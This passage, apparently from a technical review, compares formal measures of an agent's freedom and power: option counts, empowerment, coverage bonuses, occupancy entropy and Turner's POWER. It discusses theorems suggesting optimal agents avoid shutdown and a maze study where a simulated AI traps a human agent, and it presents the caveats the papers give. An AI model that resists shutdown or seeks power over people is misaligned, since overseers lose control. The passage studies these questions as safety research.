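To illustrate the proof with rooms, let $a_1$ and $a_2$ be hall A's rooms and $b_1$, $b_2$ and $b_3$ be three of hall B's. By the first axiom, $\{a_1\}$ ties with $\{b_1\}$. By independence, adding $a_2$ to both leaves them tied, so $\{a_1,a_2\}$ ties with $\{b_1,a_2\}$. Likewise, $\{a_2\}$ ties with $\{b_2\}$, and adding $b_1$ to both shows that $\{b_1,a_2\}$ ties with $\{b_1,b_2\}$. So any two rooms are as good as any other two. By the second axiom, $\{b_1,b_2\}$ beats $\{b_1\}$. Adding $b_3$ to both shows that three rooms beat two, and the same steps work for sets of any size.

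Pattanaik and Xu themselves call counting a "naive principle" and illustrate its flaw with an example, which Basteck and Lojkine (2025) recount in *Power and freedom in mechanisms*. A traveller who can already go by blue car gains the option of a red car. On a plain count, the red car adds as much freedom as any other means of transport would.

The problem comes from the independence axiom. A traveller who can only take the train has as much freedom as one who can only take a blue car, since neither has a choice. If both are then also offered a red car, the axiom implies that they are still equally free. But the first traveller gains more freedom, because she can now choose between rail and road, while the other can choose only the color of the car. How much freedom an option adds depends on the options already available, and the independence axiom doesn't allow for this.

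Economists have tried to fix this in several ways. Ryan describes a later rule that Pattanaik and Xu proposed in 2000, which sorts options into groups whose members are all similar to one another and counts the groups. Someone has to judge which options are similar. Basteck and Lojkine instead derive similarity from preferences, merging two outcomes only if the person would be indifferent between them under every preference they might have. Their method would still count the two cars separately for anyone who might care about color.

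In *Essential Alternatives and Freedom Rankings*, Puppe and Xu count only "essential" options, whose removal would reduce freedom. The plain count is the special case in which every option is essential. But their rule can rank sets in a cycle. Suppose option $x$ makes $y$, $z$ and $w$ inessential whenever it is available, but doesn't affect $u$ and $v$. Then $\{y,z,w\}$ beats $\{u,v\}$ by three to two, $\{u,v\}$ beats $\{x\}$ by two to one, and $\{x\}$ beats $\{y,z,w\}$ by one to zero.

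Empowerment has the same difficulty with near-duplicates. If one of hall A's two rooms became four rooms that differed only in their wallpaper, the hall would have five rooms and a higher empowerment than hall B, provided the agent's sensors could detect wallpaper. The designer's choice of sensors (or of noise, in a continuous world) determines which states count as different, as the economists' similarity judgments do for options.

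There is still a good case for counting options when nothing is known about the person's preferences. Basteck and Lojkine prove that if every ranking of the outcomes is equally likely, a person with a larger menu has better odds of getting a highly ranked outcome, and the reverse also holds. With fourteen rooms, the agent's favorite room in hall A ranks fifth on average, and its favorite in hall B ranks third. A room picked at random, as in hall C, has an average rank of 7.5. Rankings are not equally likely when some options are near-duplicates, since someone who ranks the red car first will rarely rank the blue car last.

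### Rewards for new places

The simplest coverage bonus counts visits. If $N(s)$ is the number of times the agent has visited state $s$, including the present visit, the bonus is

$$r(s) = \frac{1}{\sqrt{N(s)}}$$

usually multiplied by a constant. The first visit pays 1, the fourth 0.5 and the hundredth 0.1.

An agent that sees the world through a camera hardly ever sees exactly the same image twice, so every count would stay at 1. Viteri, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and Barrett (2026), in *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?*, describe the solution that Bellemare and co-authors found in 2016. A predictor assigns the observation a probability $\rho$ before the agent sees it and a probability $\rho'$ after learning from it. The *pseudo-count*

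$$\hat N = \frac{\rho\,(1-\rho')}{\rho'-\rho}$$

is the number of earlier sightings that would explain such a change. If the probability rises from 1/4 to 2/5, the pseudo-count is 1. A familiar image barely changes the predictor, so its pseudo-count is high and its bonus is low.

Hazan and co-authors (2019) rewarded the spread of the agent's visits as a whole. Their objective is the entropy of the policy's state occupancy $d_\pi(s)$:

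$$H(d_\pi) = -\sum_s d_\pi(s)\,\log_2 d_\pi(s), \qquad d_\pi(s) = (1-\gamma)\sum_{t\ge 0}\gamma^t\,P(s_t = s)$$

This works like a reward of $-\log_2 d_\pi(s)$ for being in state $s$, so the agent gets the largest rewards in the states it rarely occupies. An agent that starts in a hall with $\gamma = 0.9$ spends a tenth of its discounted time there and the rest in a room. If it uses the doors equally often, the entropy of $d_\pi$ is 1.37 bits for hall A and 2.27 bits for hall B. Hall C has the highest entropy, 3.17 bits, even though the agent controls nothing there.

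Savinov and co-authors (2018) proposed a bonus with a memory $M$ that lasts for a single episode. They trained a network to judge, from two observations, whether an agent could get from one to the other in a few steps. The bonus for observation $o$ is

$$b(o) = \lambda\,[\,c - C(M,o)\,]$$

where $\lambda$ and $c$ are constants and $C(M,o)$ is close to 1 if $o$ lies within a few steps of something in memory, and close to 0 if it doesn't. Although this bonus uses reachability, it looks backward, at how far the agent has come from places it remembers. The number of places it could go next plays no part. In fact the rooms beyond the halls would earn almost nothing, since each is only one step from a hall the agent has just seen.

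The table shows what an agent would receive for being in each hall if every episode began there. The constants $\lambda$ and $c$ are both 1, and the occupancy row uses $\gamma = 0.9$.

| Reward | Hall A | Hall B | Hall C | On the hundredth visit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empowerment (bits) | 1 | 2 | 0 | Same |
| Option count | 2 | 4 | 8 | Same |
| Total reachability of rooms | 2 | 4 | 1 | Same |
| Visit-count bonus | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.1 |
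| Occupancy payment (bits) | 3.32 | 3.32 | 3.32 | Same, if the policy is the same |
| Episodic bonus | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1, because the memory is empty again |

Each of the three coverage rewards is the same for every hall on arrival. Differences appear later, as the agent visits the rooms. After a hundred episodes from the same hall, spread evenly over its rooms, the next entry into a room would earn a visit-count bonus of about 0.14 in hall A, 0.20 in hall B and 0.27 in hall C. The bonus falls most slowly in hall C because it has the most rooms. It is the same whether the agent chose the room or landed in it by chance.

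### New places and new knowledge

Designers mostly use coverage bonuses to make an agent explore and learn about its world. Salge and colleagues say empowerment is instead meant to identify good states once the agent knows how its surroundings work. They see it as a complement to curiosity, because empowerment gives an agent in a highly empowered state no reason to leave, however little it knows about the rest of the world.

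Coverage bonuses don't guarantee learning either. Viteri and colleagues imagine a machine with an alarm that will ring once after an unknown delay, or never. When the agent starts the machine, it must permanently choose one of two modes. In inspection mode, the machine reveals whether the alarm will ever ring, and then its display goes dark. In play mode, the machine doesn't reveal this, but its display stays on and shows digits and colors in response to the agent's button presses, by a rule the agent already knows.

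Over any period of 64 steps or more, every policy that maximizes the visit-count bonus skips the inspection, because the running display keeps producing a wider range of observations. Every policy that maximizes average or discounted empowerment also skips it, but because the buttons control the digit. In a separate world with three states, every policy that maximizes occupancy entropy picks a state at random and stays there, learning nothing from the choice. These results concern perfect maximizers, and a real agent might still learn something useful during training.

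*Enhancing Diversity in Parallel Agents* (2025) trains several agents, acting at the same time in separate copies of one world, to maximize the entropy of the states they visit. With four agents in hall B, each could take a different door, and a single round would cover every room. The paper also tests how useful the collected data are for learning tasks later.

### The maximum occupancy principle

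In *Complex behavior from intrinsic motivation to occupy future action-state path space* (Ramírez-Ruiz, Grytskyy and colleagues, 2024), variety is the whole point of behaviour and not a means to learning. Under the paper's *maximum occupancy principle*, an agent tries to make its future path of actions and states as varied as possible. It maximizes

$$V_\pi(s) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t\ge 0}\gamma^t\big(\alpha\,H(A\mid s_t) + \beta\,H(S'\mid s_t,a_t)\big)\right]$$

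The first entropy measures how unpredictably the agent acts, and the second how unpredictably the world responds. The weights $\alpha$ and $\beta$ set their relative importance. Food has no value in itself here, but a starved agent can only stay put, so its entropy is zero forever. *Intrinsic motivation as constrained entropy maximization* (2025) describes this as a reversal of the usual view that curiosity serves reward, because here reward serves continued exploration.

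Like Pattanaik and Xu, Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues derive their measure from axioms. They assume that the gain from a path depends only on its probability $p$, that it falls smoothly as $p$ rises, and that the expected gain from a two-step path is the sum of the expected gains from its steps. Because probabilities multiply along a path while gains must add, only $-k\ln p$ fits, and its average is entropy. Empowerment doesn't meet the last condition, because the mutual information of a whole path generally differs from the sum over its steps. But since the occupancy measure depends only on probability, it counts two nearly identical outcomes as fully different, a weakness it shares with the option count.

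With $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0$, hall A is worth 1 bit and hall B 2 bits, as with empowerment. Hall C's value depends on how many actions the designer provides in it. With a single exit button it is worth 0 bits, but with eight buttons that all do the same thing it is worth 3. If $\beta$ is positive, the agent also values the random draw. Hall C with one button is then worth $3\beta$ bits, which is more than hall B when $\beta$ exceeds 2/3. Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues note that a negative $\beta$ would give something close to empowerment. With $\beta = -1$ and eight useless buttons, hall C is worth $3 - 3 = 0$ bits.

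The best policy under this principle chooses actions at random, with weighted probabilities. When $\beta = 0$ and the world is deterministic, the agent takes each action with a probability proportional to $e^{\gamma V(s')/\alpha}$, where $V(s')$ is the value (in nats) of the state that action leads to. In the lobby example, an empowerment-seeking agent always picks hall B. With one button in hall C and $\gamma = 0.9$, an occupancy agent would enter hall B 55% of the time, hall A 29% and hall C 16%.

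*Belief-Based Maximum Occupancy Principle and Active Inference* (2026) extends the principle to agents that receive noisy observations and so must act on a belief about their current state.

### Occupancy agents and empowerment agents compared

Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues first built a grid of four connected rooms, each five cells by five with food in one corner. At each step, an agent chooses from up to nine moves and loses a unit of energy. It dies when it has none left. The occupancy agent, with $\beta = 0$ and $\gamma = 0.99$, entered all four rooms and visited every cell over 50,000 steps, except when the food provided little energy. When its own energy was low, it walked to the food with almost no randomness. They also trained an agent with a reward for staying alive and made 45% of its moves random, so that it lived about as long as the occupancy agent. This second agent spent most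 of its time around one food source.

The empowerment agent in this grid computed five-step empowerment with the Blahut–Arimoto algorithm and always moved to the neighboring state with the highest empowerment. It went back and forth between the food and the middle of a room, where it could reach the most cells.

The other test used a cart on a short track, with a pole hinged to the cart. The agent can push the cart left or right, hard or gently, or do nothing, and it "dies" if the cart reaches the end of the track or the pole tilts more than 36 degrees. The occupancy agent used most of the track and kept the pole swinging from side to side, which Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues call dancing. For the empowerment agent, they looked three actions ahead, holding each action for ten time steps, and added a little noise to the predicted outcomes. This agent kept the pole nearly upright with constant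 small corrections, much like an agent rewarded only for survival. Its only randomness came from errors in estimating empowerment.

Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues conclude from these tests that their principle produces much more variable behaviour than empowerment does. That is true of the agents they built, but it is also expected, because the occupancy agent maximizes variability. The evidence on the empowerment agents consists mainly of maps and videos. The agents also differed in how far ahead they looked. The occupancy agent used $\gamma = 0.99$, so an event a hundred steps away kept 37% of its weight. The empowerment agent looked five steps ahead, which is barely enough to get from the middle of one room into the next. Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues kept this horizon short because nine moves over five steps already make 59,049 sequences. A longer horizon might have drawn the empowerment agent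 to the doorways between rooms, but it would probably have settled there too, since an agent that always moves to the best neighbouring state has no reason to wander.

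## What does value averaged over many goals measure?

Empowerment, option counts and coverage bonuses leave goals out of the calculation. Another approach is to work out how well an agent could do at each of many possible goals, then average the results.

### Menus and future tastes

Kreps (1979) used this idea in economics long before it reached reinforcement learning. In *A Representation Theorem for "Preference for Flexibility"*, he studied people who choose a menu now and pick one item from it later.

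A person who knows what she will want can rank each menu by its best item, so a merged menu is worth no more to her than the better of the two. A person who is unsure of her future tastes can gain from the merger. Suppose a diner is equally likely to be in the mood for fish or for pasta. In a fish mood she values fish at 10 and pasta at 4, and in a pasta mood she values fish at 3 and pasta at 9. Either dish alone is worth 6.5 to her on average, but a menu with both is worth 9.5 because she can choose once she knows her mood.

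In general, if taste $t$ has probability $p(t)$ and gives item $x$ the value $u_t(x)$, a menu $M$ is worth

$$V(M) = \sum_t p(t)\,\max_{x \in M} u_t(x)$$

A larger menu is never worse, because adding items to a set cannot lower its maximum.

Kreps's theorem goes in the other direction, from the person's choices to her tastes. Suppose we see only how she ranks menus, and that her ranking is complete and consistent. Suppose also that she never ranks a menu below a part of itself, and that if adding some items to a menu doesn't make it better, adding them after the menu has grown doesn't either. Then we can describe her as if she were uncertain about her future tastes and ranked menus by the formula above. The theorem doesn't show that she actually has any such tastes in mind.

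The formula also handles the red and blue cars that were a problem for Pattanaik and Xu's counting rule. A red car adds almost nothing to the value of a menu that already has a blue one, if the person would value the two about equally whatever her tastes turned out to be. Unlike the counting rule, though, the formula requires someone to specify the possible tastes and their probabilities.

### The definition of POWER

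Turner and colleagues apply the same idea to an agent in a Markov decision process. Reward functions take the place of tastes, and the futures that the agent can bring about take the place of the menu. The POWER of a state $s$ is

$$\text{POWER}_{\mathcal{D}}(s,\gamma) = \frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\ \mathbb{E}_{R\sim\mathcal{D}}\left[V^*_R(s,\gamma) - R(s)\right]$$

Here $\mathcal{D}$ is a probability distribution over reward functions, $R$ is a reward function drawn from it, and $V^*_R(s,\gamma)$ is the optimal value of state $s$ under $R$. Turner and colleagues also define a version for imperfect agents.

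The formula then subtracts $R(s)$, the reward for being in $s$ at the start. The agent can't change where it starts, so this reward doesn't reflect its control over the future. If the agent can stay in $s$ or return to it, the rewards for later time steps in $s$ still count.

The factor in front keeps POWER from growing without limit as the agent becomes more patient. Suppose every state's reward is an independent random number, uniform between 0 and 1. Hall A's average optimal value is then 6.5 with $\gamma = 0.9$ and 66.5 with $\gamma = 0.99$, although the hall and its rooms haven't changed. The discount weights on all future steps, $\gamma + \gamma^2 + \dots$, add up to $\gamma/(1-\gamma)$, and the factor divides by this sum. POWER is therefore a weighted average of the rewards a perfect agent would collect from the next step onward, so it lies between 0 and 1 if every reward does.

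For the halls, the calculation is short. An agent that enters a room stays there forever, so the weighted average of its future rewards is just that room's reward. From a hall with $n$ doors, a perfect agent picks the best of $n$ random rewards. The best is below $x$ only if all $n$ are, which has probability $x^n$, so on average the best reward is

$$\int_0^1 (1-x^n)\,dx = \frac{n}{n+1}$$

Hall A's POWER is 2/3 and hall B's is 4/5. Hall C's is 1/2, because the agent gets a random room and the average reward of a room is 1/2. Every room also has a POWER of 1/2, so by this measure hall C gives the agent no more power than a dead end. Each extra door adds less to a hall's POWER than the one before. The second adds 1/6, and the tenth adds less than 0.01.

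POWER also reflects how much time an agent can spend in a good state. In an example from Turner and colleagues, the agent can stay in its current state or visit one neighbor, but it must return immediately after each visit. If the neighbor has the higher reward, the agent can collect it only every other step. With $\gamma = 0.9$ and the same random rewards, the POWER of this state is 0.59, compared with 0.50 for a dead end and 0.67 if the agent could stay in either state.

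### When one state's options include a copy of another's

All these numbers assume independent, uniform rewards. Turner and colleagues also proved a comparison that holds for a much wider range of distributions.

Turner and colleagues start from a list of the futures that an agent can bring about from a state, each described by the discounted time the agent spends in every state. Hall A's list has two entries, one for each room, and hall B's has four. Swapping the labels of hall A and hall B, and of each of hall A's rooms with one of hall B's, turns every entry on hall A's list into an entry on hall B's. They then say that hall B's list *contains a copy* of hall A's.

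According to their theorem, a state whose list contains such a copy has at least as much POWER as the other state under most reward distributions. "Most" is defined here by comparing all versions of a bounded-reward distribution that differ only in which states get which rewards. For any such distribution, at least as many versions give hall B more POWER as give hall A more, because the swap turns each version that favors hall A into a different version that favors hall B. Hall B also has two rooms beyond the copy, so for some distributions, strictly more versions favor hall B.

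The simplest case is a reward of 1 in a single state and 0 everywhere else. The halls and rooms make 17 states, so there are 17 possible placements of the reward. Four are in hall B's rooms, two are in hall A's, and the other eleven leave the halls tied. Hall B is better in four of the six placements that favor either hall, but in only four of all 17.

Randomness can easily break the condition. Hall C's list has a single entry, in which the agent's later time is spread evenly over eight rooms on average, and no relabeling turns hall A's entries into that one. When only one state is rewarding, hall C still beats hall A by eight to two, because a one-in-eight chance of a reward is better than none. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that irregular randomness can make this kind of similarity hard to find.

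Turner and colleagues also have a result for agents that maximize average reward over an endless future, without discounting. Such an agent's average reward depends only on the state or cycle of states where it ends up. In the video game Pac-Man, a player who meets a ghost enters a "game over" state and stays there, while a living player can still reach thousands of other long-run outcomes. So most reward functions make it optimal not to die straight away, even though most of them look nothing like the game's real score. Turner and colleagues apply the same reasoning to an agent that its designers can shut down, if the model represents shutdown as a state with no exit. They caution that learned policies are rarely optimal and that their results don't prove that superintelligent agents would seek power.

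### How much the choice of goals matters

The theorem compares whole families of distributions, but calculating a state's POWER requires choosing one, and the choice can reverse the ranking of states. If the only possible goal is to be in one particular room, that room has a POWER of 1, the maximum, even though the agent can never leave it. Hall B has a POWER of 0 for the same goal. Turner and colleagues give a similar example, in which a dead end has the most POWER when it is the only state with any reward.

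More surprisingly, an agent with a goal may do better by avoiding the state with more POWER. In a counterexample from Turner and colleagues, an agent can move to a state with a POWER of 3/4, the expected maximum of three random rewards, or to one with a POWER of 2/3, the expected maximum of two. Yet moving to the first state is optimal for only a third of reward functions and is a detour for the rest.

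POWER averages *how well* the agent could do, which differs from counting *how often* an action is best. The halls show how much the two can differ. Suppose that exactly one of the fourteen rooms has a reward of 1 and that each room is equally likely to have it. The last column of the table counts the goals for which an agent in the lobby should choose each hall if it already knows which room has the reward.

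| Hall | POWER, uniform rewards | POWER, one rewarding room | Goals for which the hall is best |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.67 | 0.14 | 2 |
| B | 0.80 | 0.29 | 4 |
| C | 0.50 | 0.07 | 8 |

Hall C has the least POWER under both distributions, but it is the best choice for eight of the fourteen goals, because the other halls offer no chance of getting a reward that lies in one of hall C's rooms. An agent that has to choose a hall before it learns its goal should still go to hall B, where it will succeed four times in fourteen instead of once.

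POWER is the right quantity for an agent that must wait for its goal, as in the question Ji and colleagues asked, but it is a less reliable guide to the behaviour of an agent that already has a goal.

### Maps of POWER in a maze

In *Instrumental convergence*, Harris and simonsdsuo (2022) computed POWER for every position in a small maze with 31 open cells. They drew each cell's reward independently and uniformly between 0 and 1. For a very short-sighted agent, with $\gamma = 0.01$, POWER was highest at the junctions.

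Such an agent cares almost entirely about its next step, so its POWER is close to the expected best reward among the cells it could occupy then. Because it can also stay where it is, a dead end offers two cells, a corridor three and a three-way junction four. The hall formula should therefore give scores of about 0.67, 0.75 and 0.80.

With $\gamma = 0.99$, the highest scores moved to the cells near the center of the maze, which are not very far from any other cell. Klyubin and colleagues' empowerment scores changed similarly when they lengthened the horizon from one step to ten. But neighboring cells must have similar scores when the agent is patient. Turner and colleagues proved that if an agent can move between two states in either direction in one step with certainty, and rewards lie between 0 and 1, the POWER of the two states differs by at most $1-\gamma$, which is 0.01 here.

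In their main experiments, Harris and simonsdsuo put two agents in the maze. The first agent, which represented a human, learned the best policy for each of its possible goals while it was alone. The researchers then froze these policies and trained the second agent, which represented a powerful AI, to do as well as possible with the first agent present. The two agents' goals were statistically unrelated.

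With $\gamma = 0.1$, the human agent's POWER in one position was 0.680 when the AI agent was in a corridor and 0.653 when the AI agent was at a junction. Over all 961 combinations of positions, the correlation between the two agents' POWER was about −0.54, so positions that were good for one tended to be bad for the other. For far-sighted agents, with $\gamma = 0.99$, the correlation was about −0.32.

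Harris and simonsdsuo then forbade the agents from occupying the same cell. For short-sighted agents, the conflict eased slightly, to −0.45, because agents standing next to each other got in each other's way and both had less POWER. For far-sighted agents, the conflict grew, also to −0.45. The AI agent's POWER was now highest where it could trap the human agent in a dead-end corridor. This advantage appeared fairly abruptly as the researchers raised $\gamma$ past some value above 0.9.

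Harris and simonsdsuo interpret these results as misalignment by default, meaning that agents with unrelated goals still conflict over the means of achieving them. The setup accounts for part of that conflict. In the version where agents could share a cell, neither could obstruct the other, so the AI agent's position affected the human agent's prospects only because the rewards depended on both agents' positions. The human agent also had no chance to adapt to the AI agent. The trap is better evidence of real competition because it comes from physical blocking.

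### From usefulness to pursuit

Bostrom infers that many agents are likely to pursue whatever is useful for many goals. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, argues that this inference needs its own argument. Money would help Thorstad with many goals, but it doesn't follow that he would rob a bank if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the rule of law. Most agents have several goals, and they don't sacrifice all their other goals to get something useful.

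Thorstad mainly criticizes a stronger claim, that a wide range of agents would pursue power to the point of permanently and catastrophically disempowering humanity. He argues that the theorems of Turner and colleagues don't establish this claim. As Turner and colleagues use the term, an agent seeks power when it puts itself in a better position to achieve its goals, and those goals might be to benefit humanity or save the whales.

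He also questions the counting of reward functions. Suppose we replace the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states in which the agent can do things like count sheep but which it can never leave. If Dreamland is big enough, its futures contain a copy of those available elsewhere, and the theorem implies that most reward functions favor going there. We could then make an agent safe just by telling it about Dreamland. If one replies that a sensible agent would value Dreamland's similar states alike, then the number of states no longer matters, but the original argument about shutdown relied on that number. POWER can handle such near-duplicates if the reward distribution gives similar states similar rewards, but a count over every possible relabeling treats all states as interchangeable.

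Thorstad's deepest objection is that we can learn little about a given agent from relabeled goals. He values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping the two numbers gives another possible set of values, but he was never likely to have it, given how people acquire values. Listing more crimes he could commit would add many more relabelings that favor crime, without making him any more likely to commit one.

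The best reply is Tarsney (2025), *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, which responds to a 2024 version of Thorstad's paper. Tarsney considers an agent whose goals we know almost nothing about. He assumes that all outcomes are equally likely to be the one it values most, that it isn't indifferent between all outcomes, and that any other pattern of preferences is possible. He measures its power in a situation by the set of *lotteries* it can bring about, where a lottery assigns a probability to each final outcome.

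Such an agent is more likely than not to choose a situation that offers every lottery another does, plus some more. Tarsney also describes a case in which the choice is practically certain. Suppose the larger set lets the agent take any lottery in the smaller set and move a little probability from any outcome to any other. Any agent that prefers some outcomes to others can then do strictly better with the larger set. Having more of an all-purpose resource, such as money or energy, might have roughly this effect.

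These results are about what agents would choose, so they bear directly on Thorstad's gap between usefulness and pursuit. They also imply that agents would sometimes take risks to gain power. If the smaller set is worth 0.6 to an agent and the larger one 0.7, the agent should accept up to a one-in-seven risk of an outcome worth 0 to get the larger set.

But these two results don't cover the bank robber. Robbing a bank brings money but rules out every outcome in which the robber stayed honest, so neither choice offers everything the other does. Tarsney concedes that most real choices involve such trade-offs. He also proves that no complete ranking of situations by power can predict the choices of agents with unknown goals.

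His proof compares two kinds of control over ten possible outcomes. In the first situation, the agent can rule out any one outcome, leaving the other nine equally likely. In the second, it can raise any one outcome's probability to 3/12, leaving the others at 1/12 each. An agent that is happy with every outcome but one prefers the first situation, where it is certain to be satisfied instead of having an 11/12 chance. An agent that wants just one outcome prefers the second, where its chance is 1/4 instead of 1/9. Which situation gives more power depends on which kind of agent is more common, so POWER can rank the two only after someone has chosen a distribution of goals.

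Tarsney thinks the argument is strongest for agents with a good chance of near-absolute power, the ability to bring about almost any outcome with near certainty. Agents with almost any goal would find such power attractive, unless their prospects are already very good or seeking it would require too great a sacrifice. He expects the argument to be much less predictive in a world of many competing agents, where seeking power is risky and rules out things like a quiet private life.

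He doesn't claim that real AI systems will have anything like random goals, and Thorstad's objection about relabeled goals still has force here. Training is supposed to make some goals far more likely than others. Neither Tarsney nor Turner and colleagues model training, so their theorems don't show how far the resulting goals would differ from random ones.

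## Does high empowerment guarantee doing well on an unknown task?

POWER is an average over goals, so a state with high POWER is useful for those goals by definition. Empowerment is defined without goals, so a designer who rewards an agent for empowerment needs some other reason to expect useful behaviour. Salge and colleagues offered one in their AI Empowerment Hypothesis, the conjecture that seeking empowerment helps with a range of tasks. They cited examples such as balancing a pole and finding the middle of a maze. They also noted that an agent that maximizes empowerment won't seek out the state a designer wants if that state isn't highly empowered. They left open when empowerment would help with a task specified later.

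Researchers still build on the idea. *Information-Theoretic Policy Pre-Training with Empowerment* (2025), for example, first trains policies for empowerment, which is meant to let them adapt quickly to every later task.

In October 2026 Ji and colleagues gave what they call a partial answer to the hypothesis. They proved that empowerment guarantees a minimum average reward if the world has finitely many states, no state is more likely to be rewarding than another, and the agent can pick among its skills once it learns the task. The guarantee can vanish in continuous worlds or when some states are more likely to be rewarding than others. Even where it holds, an agent waiting to learn its task isn't always better off in the state with more empowerment.

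### The futures an agent can bring about

The proof uses state occupancies, which are the shares of discounted future time an agent spends in each state. With $\gamma = 0.9$, an agent in hall A that takes the first door has an occupancy of 0.1 for the hall and 0.9 for the first room. If it takes the second door, the 0.9 is for the second room instead. If it chooses by tossing a coin, each room has an occupancy of 0.45. All of hall A's possible occupancies therefore lie on a line between two endpoints. Hall B's fill a solid with four corners, one for each room. Hall C's are a single point, because every policy there has the same occupancy.

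In any world with finitely many states and actions, the reachable occupancies form a polytope, a flat-sided shape without dents. It has no dents because an agent can always mix two policies. Eysenbach, Salakhutdinov and Levine (2021), in *The Information Geometry of Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning*, used this shape to study which policies are best for which tasks. If $d(s)$ is a policy's occupancy of state $s$ and $r(s)$ is the reward there, the policy's average reward is

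$$\sum_s d(s)\,r(s)$$

where the average gives later steps less weight. Suppose hall B's rooms pay 3, 7, 1 and 2 and the hall itself pays nothing. The four corners then earn 2.7, 6.3, 0.9 and 1.8, and any mixture earns something in between. A mixture can never beat the best policy in it, so for every reward function some best policy lies at a corner. Eysenbach and colleagues also show that every corner is best for some reward function.

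### Empowerment as a radius

To measure the size of this shape, we need a way to compare two occupancies $p$ and $q$. The *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, or KL divergence, is

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p\,\|\,q) = \sum_s p(s)\,\log_2\frac{p(s)}{q(s)}$$

The divergence of $p$ from $q$ measures how much evidence, on average, a state drawn from $p$ gives that it came from $p$ and not $q$. If $p$ assigns a state probability 1 and $q$ assigns it 1/4, the divergence is 2 bits. Swapping $p$ and $q$ usually changes the result, so the divergence isn't an ordinary distance.

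Ji and colleagues proved that empowerment is the radius of the reachable shape when one measures it with this divergence:

$$\mathcal{E}(s) = \min_q\ \max_{p \in \mathcal{P}(s)} D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p\,\|\,q)$$

Here $\mathcal{P}(s)$ is the set of occupancies the agent can reach from $s$, and $q$ is a candidate center. The best center minimizes the largest divergence between it and any reachable occupancy.

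Their version of empowerment uses skills that react to the current state, and it is based on the state at a random time, when each step has a chance of $1-\gamma$ of being the last. For hall B, the center assigns probability 0.1 to the hall and 0.225 to each room. Each corner also assigns 0.1 to the hall but puts 0.9 on one room, so its divergence from the center is $0.9\log_2(0.9/0.225)$, or 1.8 bits. Hall A's radius is 0.9 bits and hall C's is 0. These are nine-tenths of the halls' earlier scores, because one time in ten, time runs out before the agent leaves the hall.

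The damaged lamp box shows the same geometry with noise. The quantity $d(a)$ in the Blahut–Arimoto algorithm is the KL divergence from the outcomes of one action to the average outcomes. The algorithm converged when both buttons had a divergence of 0.322 bits, which was also the box's empowerment. The chance of a green light ranges from 0 to 0.5, and the center is at 0.2, closer to the reliable button than to the faulty one, because KL divergence handles certainty and uncertainty differently.

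Mutual information is the average divergence between the skills and their overall mixture, so an agent can raise it by dropping any skill that is closer to that mixture than the others. A blend of two different skills is always closer to the mixture than the farther of the two, so the agent drops blends too. The remaining skills sit at corners of the shape, all at the same divergence from the mixture. *Learning to Perceive the World Through Control* (Bastankhah, Broderick and Eysenbach, 2026) describes them as "extreme" ways of affecting the future.

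These skills usually occupy only some of the corners. Eysenbach and colleagues prove that there are at most as many distinct skills as states, unless extra corners lie at exactly the same divergence. A grid of 25 cells with five actions therefore allows at most 25 skills, whereas the number of corners could be as high as $5^{25}$, about $3\times10^{17}$. One of their examples with three states has only two skills. Each learned skill is best for some task, but an agent limited to its learned skills may lack the best policy for many other tasks.

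### Time saved by committing to a skill

Ji and colleagues also express empowerment in terms of time. Suppose the agent makes repeated trials from the same state, following one skill in each trial until the random stopping time. We count the trials it needs before one ends in a particular state. Empowerment is the average reduction in the logarithm of that number when the agent commits to a suitable skill instead of picking a new one at random for each trial.

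In hall B, an agent that picks doors at random ends a trial in a given room with probability 0.225, so it needs 4.44 trials on average. Committing to the right door cuts this to 1.11, a fourfold saving, or 2 bits. One trial in ten ends in the hall and saves nothing, so the overall average is again 1.8 bits. Ji and colleagues also define a related measure for an agent that chains skills without going back. It gives the saving as a distance in time, which still makes sense in continuous spaces, where an agent almost never hits an exact point.

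They connect this result with bottlenecks such as doorways, where going left or right soon leads to quite different places. The evidence that doorways score highest comes from small gridworlds. The equation holds for every state, so it doesn't prove this.

In an open five-by-five grid, empowerment was highest in the middle. Ji and colleagues then built an eight-by-eight grid with walls that left only a narrow opening between two sides. With $\gamma = 0.5$, the stopping time comes an average of one step after the start. In that case, empowerment was highest at the opening when the opening was in the center of the grid, but highest in the middle of each side when the opening was in a corner. With $\gamma = 0.95$, which gives an average of 19 steps, the opening had high empowerment in both places.

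In another five-by-five grid, the agent starts at the bottom of a hallway and can pick up a key at the top, which it needs to enter certain parts of the grid. An agent that maximized empowerment walked up to the key, took it, and went back to the center square. An agent can reach many more futures from the center with the key than without it.

For these maps, Ji and colleagues drew 500 or 1,000 random reward functions for each starting state and solved for the best policy under each. This method finds many corners of the reachable shape but can miss others, so the scores are lower bounds on empowerment. It also requires a small, fully known world. *Scaling Empowered Agents* (2026), from the same group, trains agents on estimates of potential empowerment at a larger scale.

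### What the agent gains when the task arrives

Whether a large radius helps depends on what the agent does once it has a task. Eysenbach and colleagues considered an agent that starts from the average occupancy of its skills and incurs a penalty, measured in KL divergence, for moving away from it. They proved that this starting point minimizes the worst-case loss over all reward functions. That loss includes the penalty for adapting and equals the radius. A wider range of futures is therefore a disadvantage in this setting, because reaching the farthest one carries a larger penalty.

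That agent is also unrealistic, as Eysenbach and colleagues acknowledge, because it can adjust its occupancy directly without learning how. Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Task Adaptation from Skills*, point out that most practical methods start from one learned skill rather than the average. How well such a method adapts then depends on how far the nearest skill is from the behaviour the task requires, and high mutual information doesn't ensure that this gap is small. In their example, five corners lie at the same divergence from the centre. Two sets of three skills have the same mutual information, even though one set is well spread out and the other contains two skills that do nearly the same thing.

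Ji and colleagues consider an agent that picks the best of its trained skills and makes no further changes. Each state's reward is an independent draw from a normal distribution with mean 0. In the simplest case, the variance equals the number of states. For each draw, the agent sees the rewards and selects the skill with the highest average reward. If $J$ is what it earns on average over all draws, then

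$$J \ \ge\ \frac{I}{c\sqrt{2\pi}}, \qquad c = \max_{x>0}\frac{\ln(1+x)}{\sqrt{x}} \approx 0.80$$

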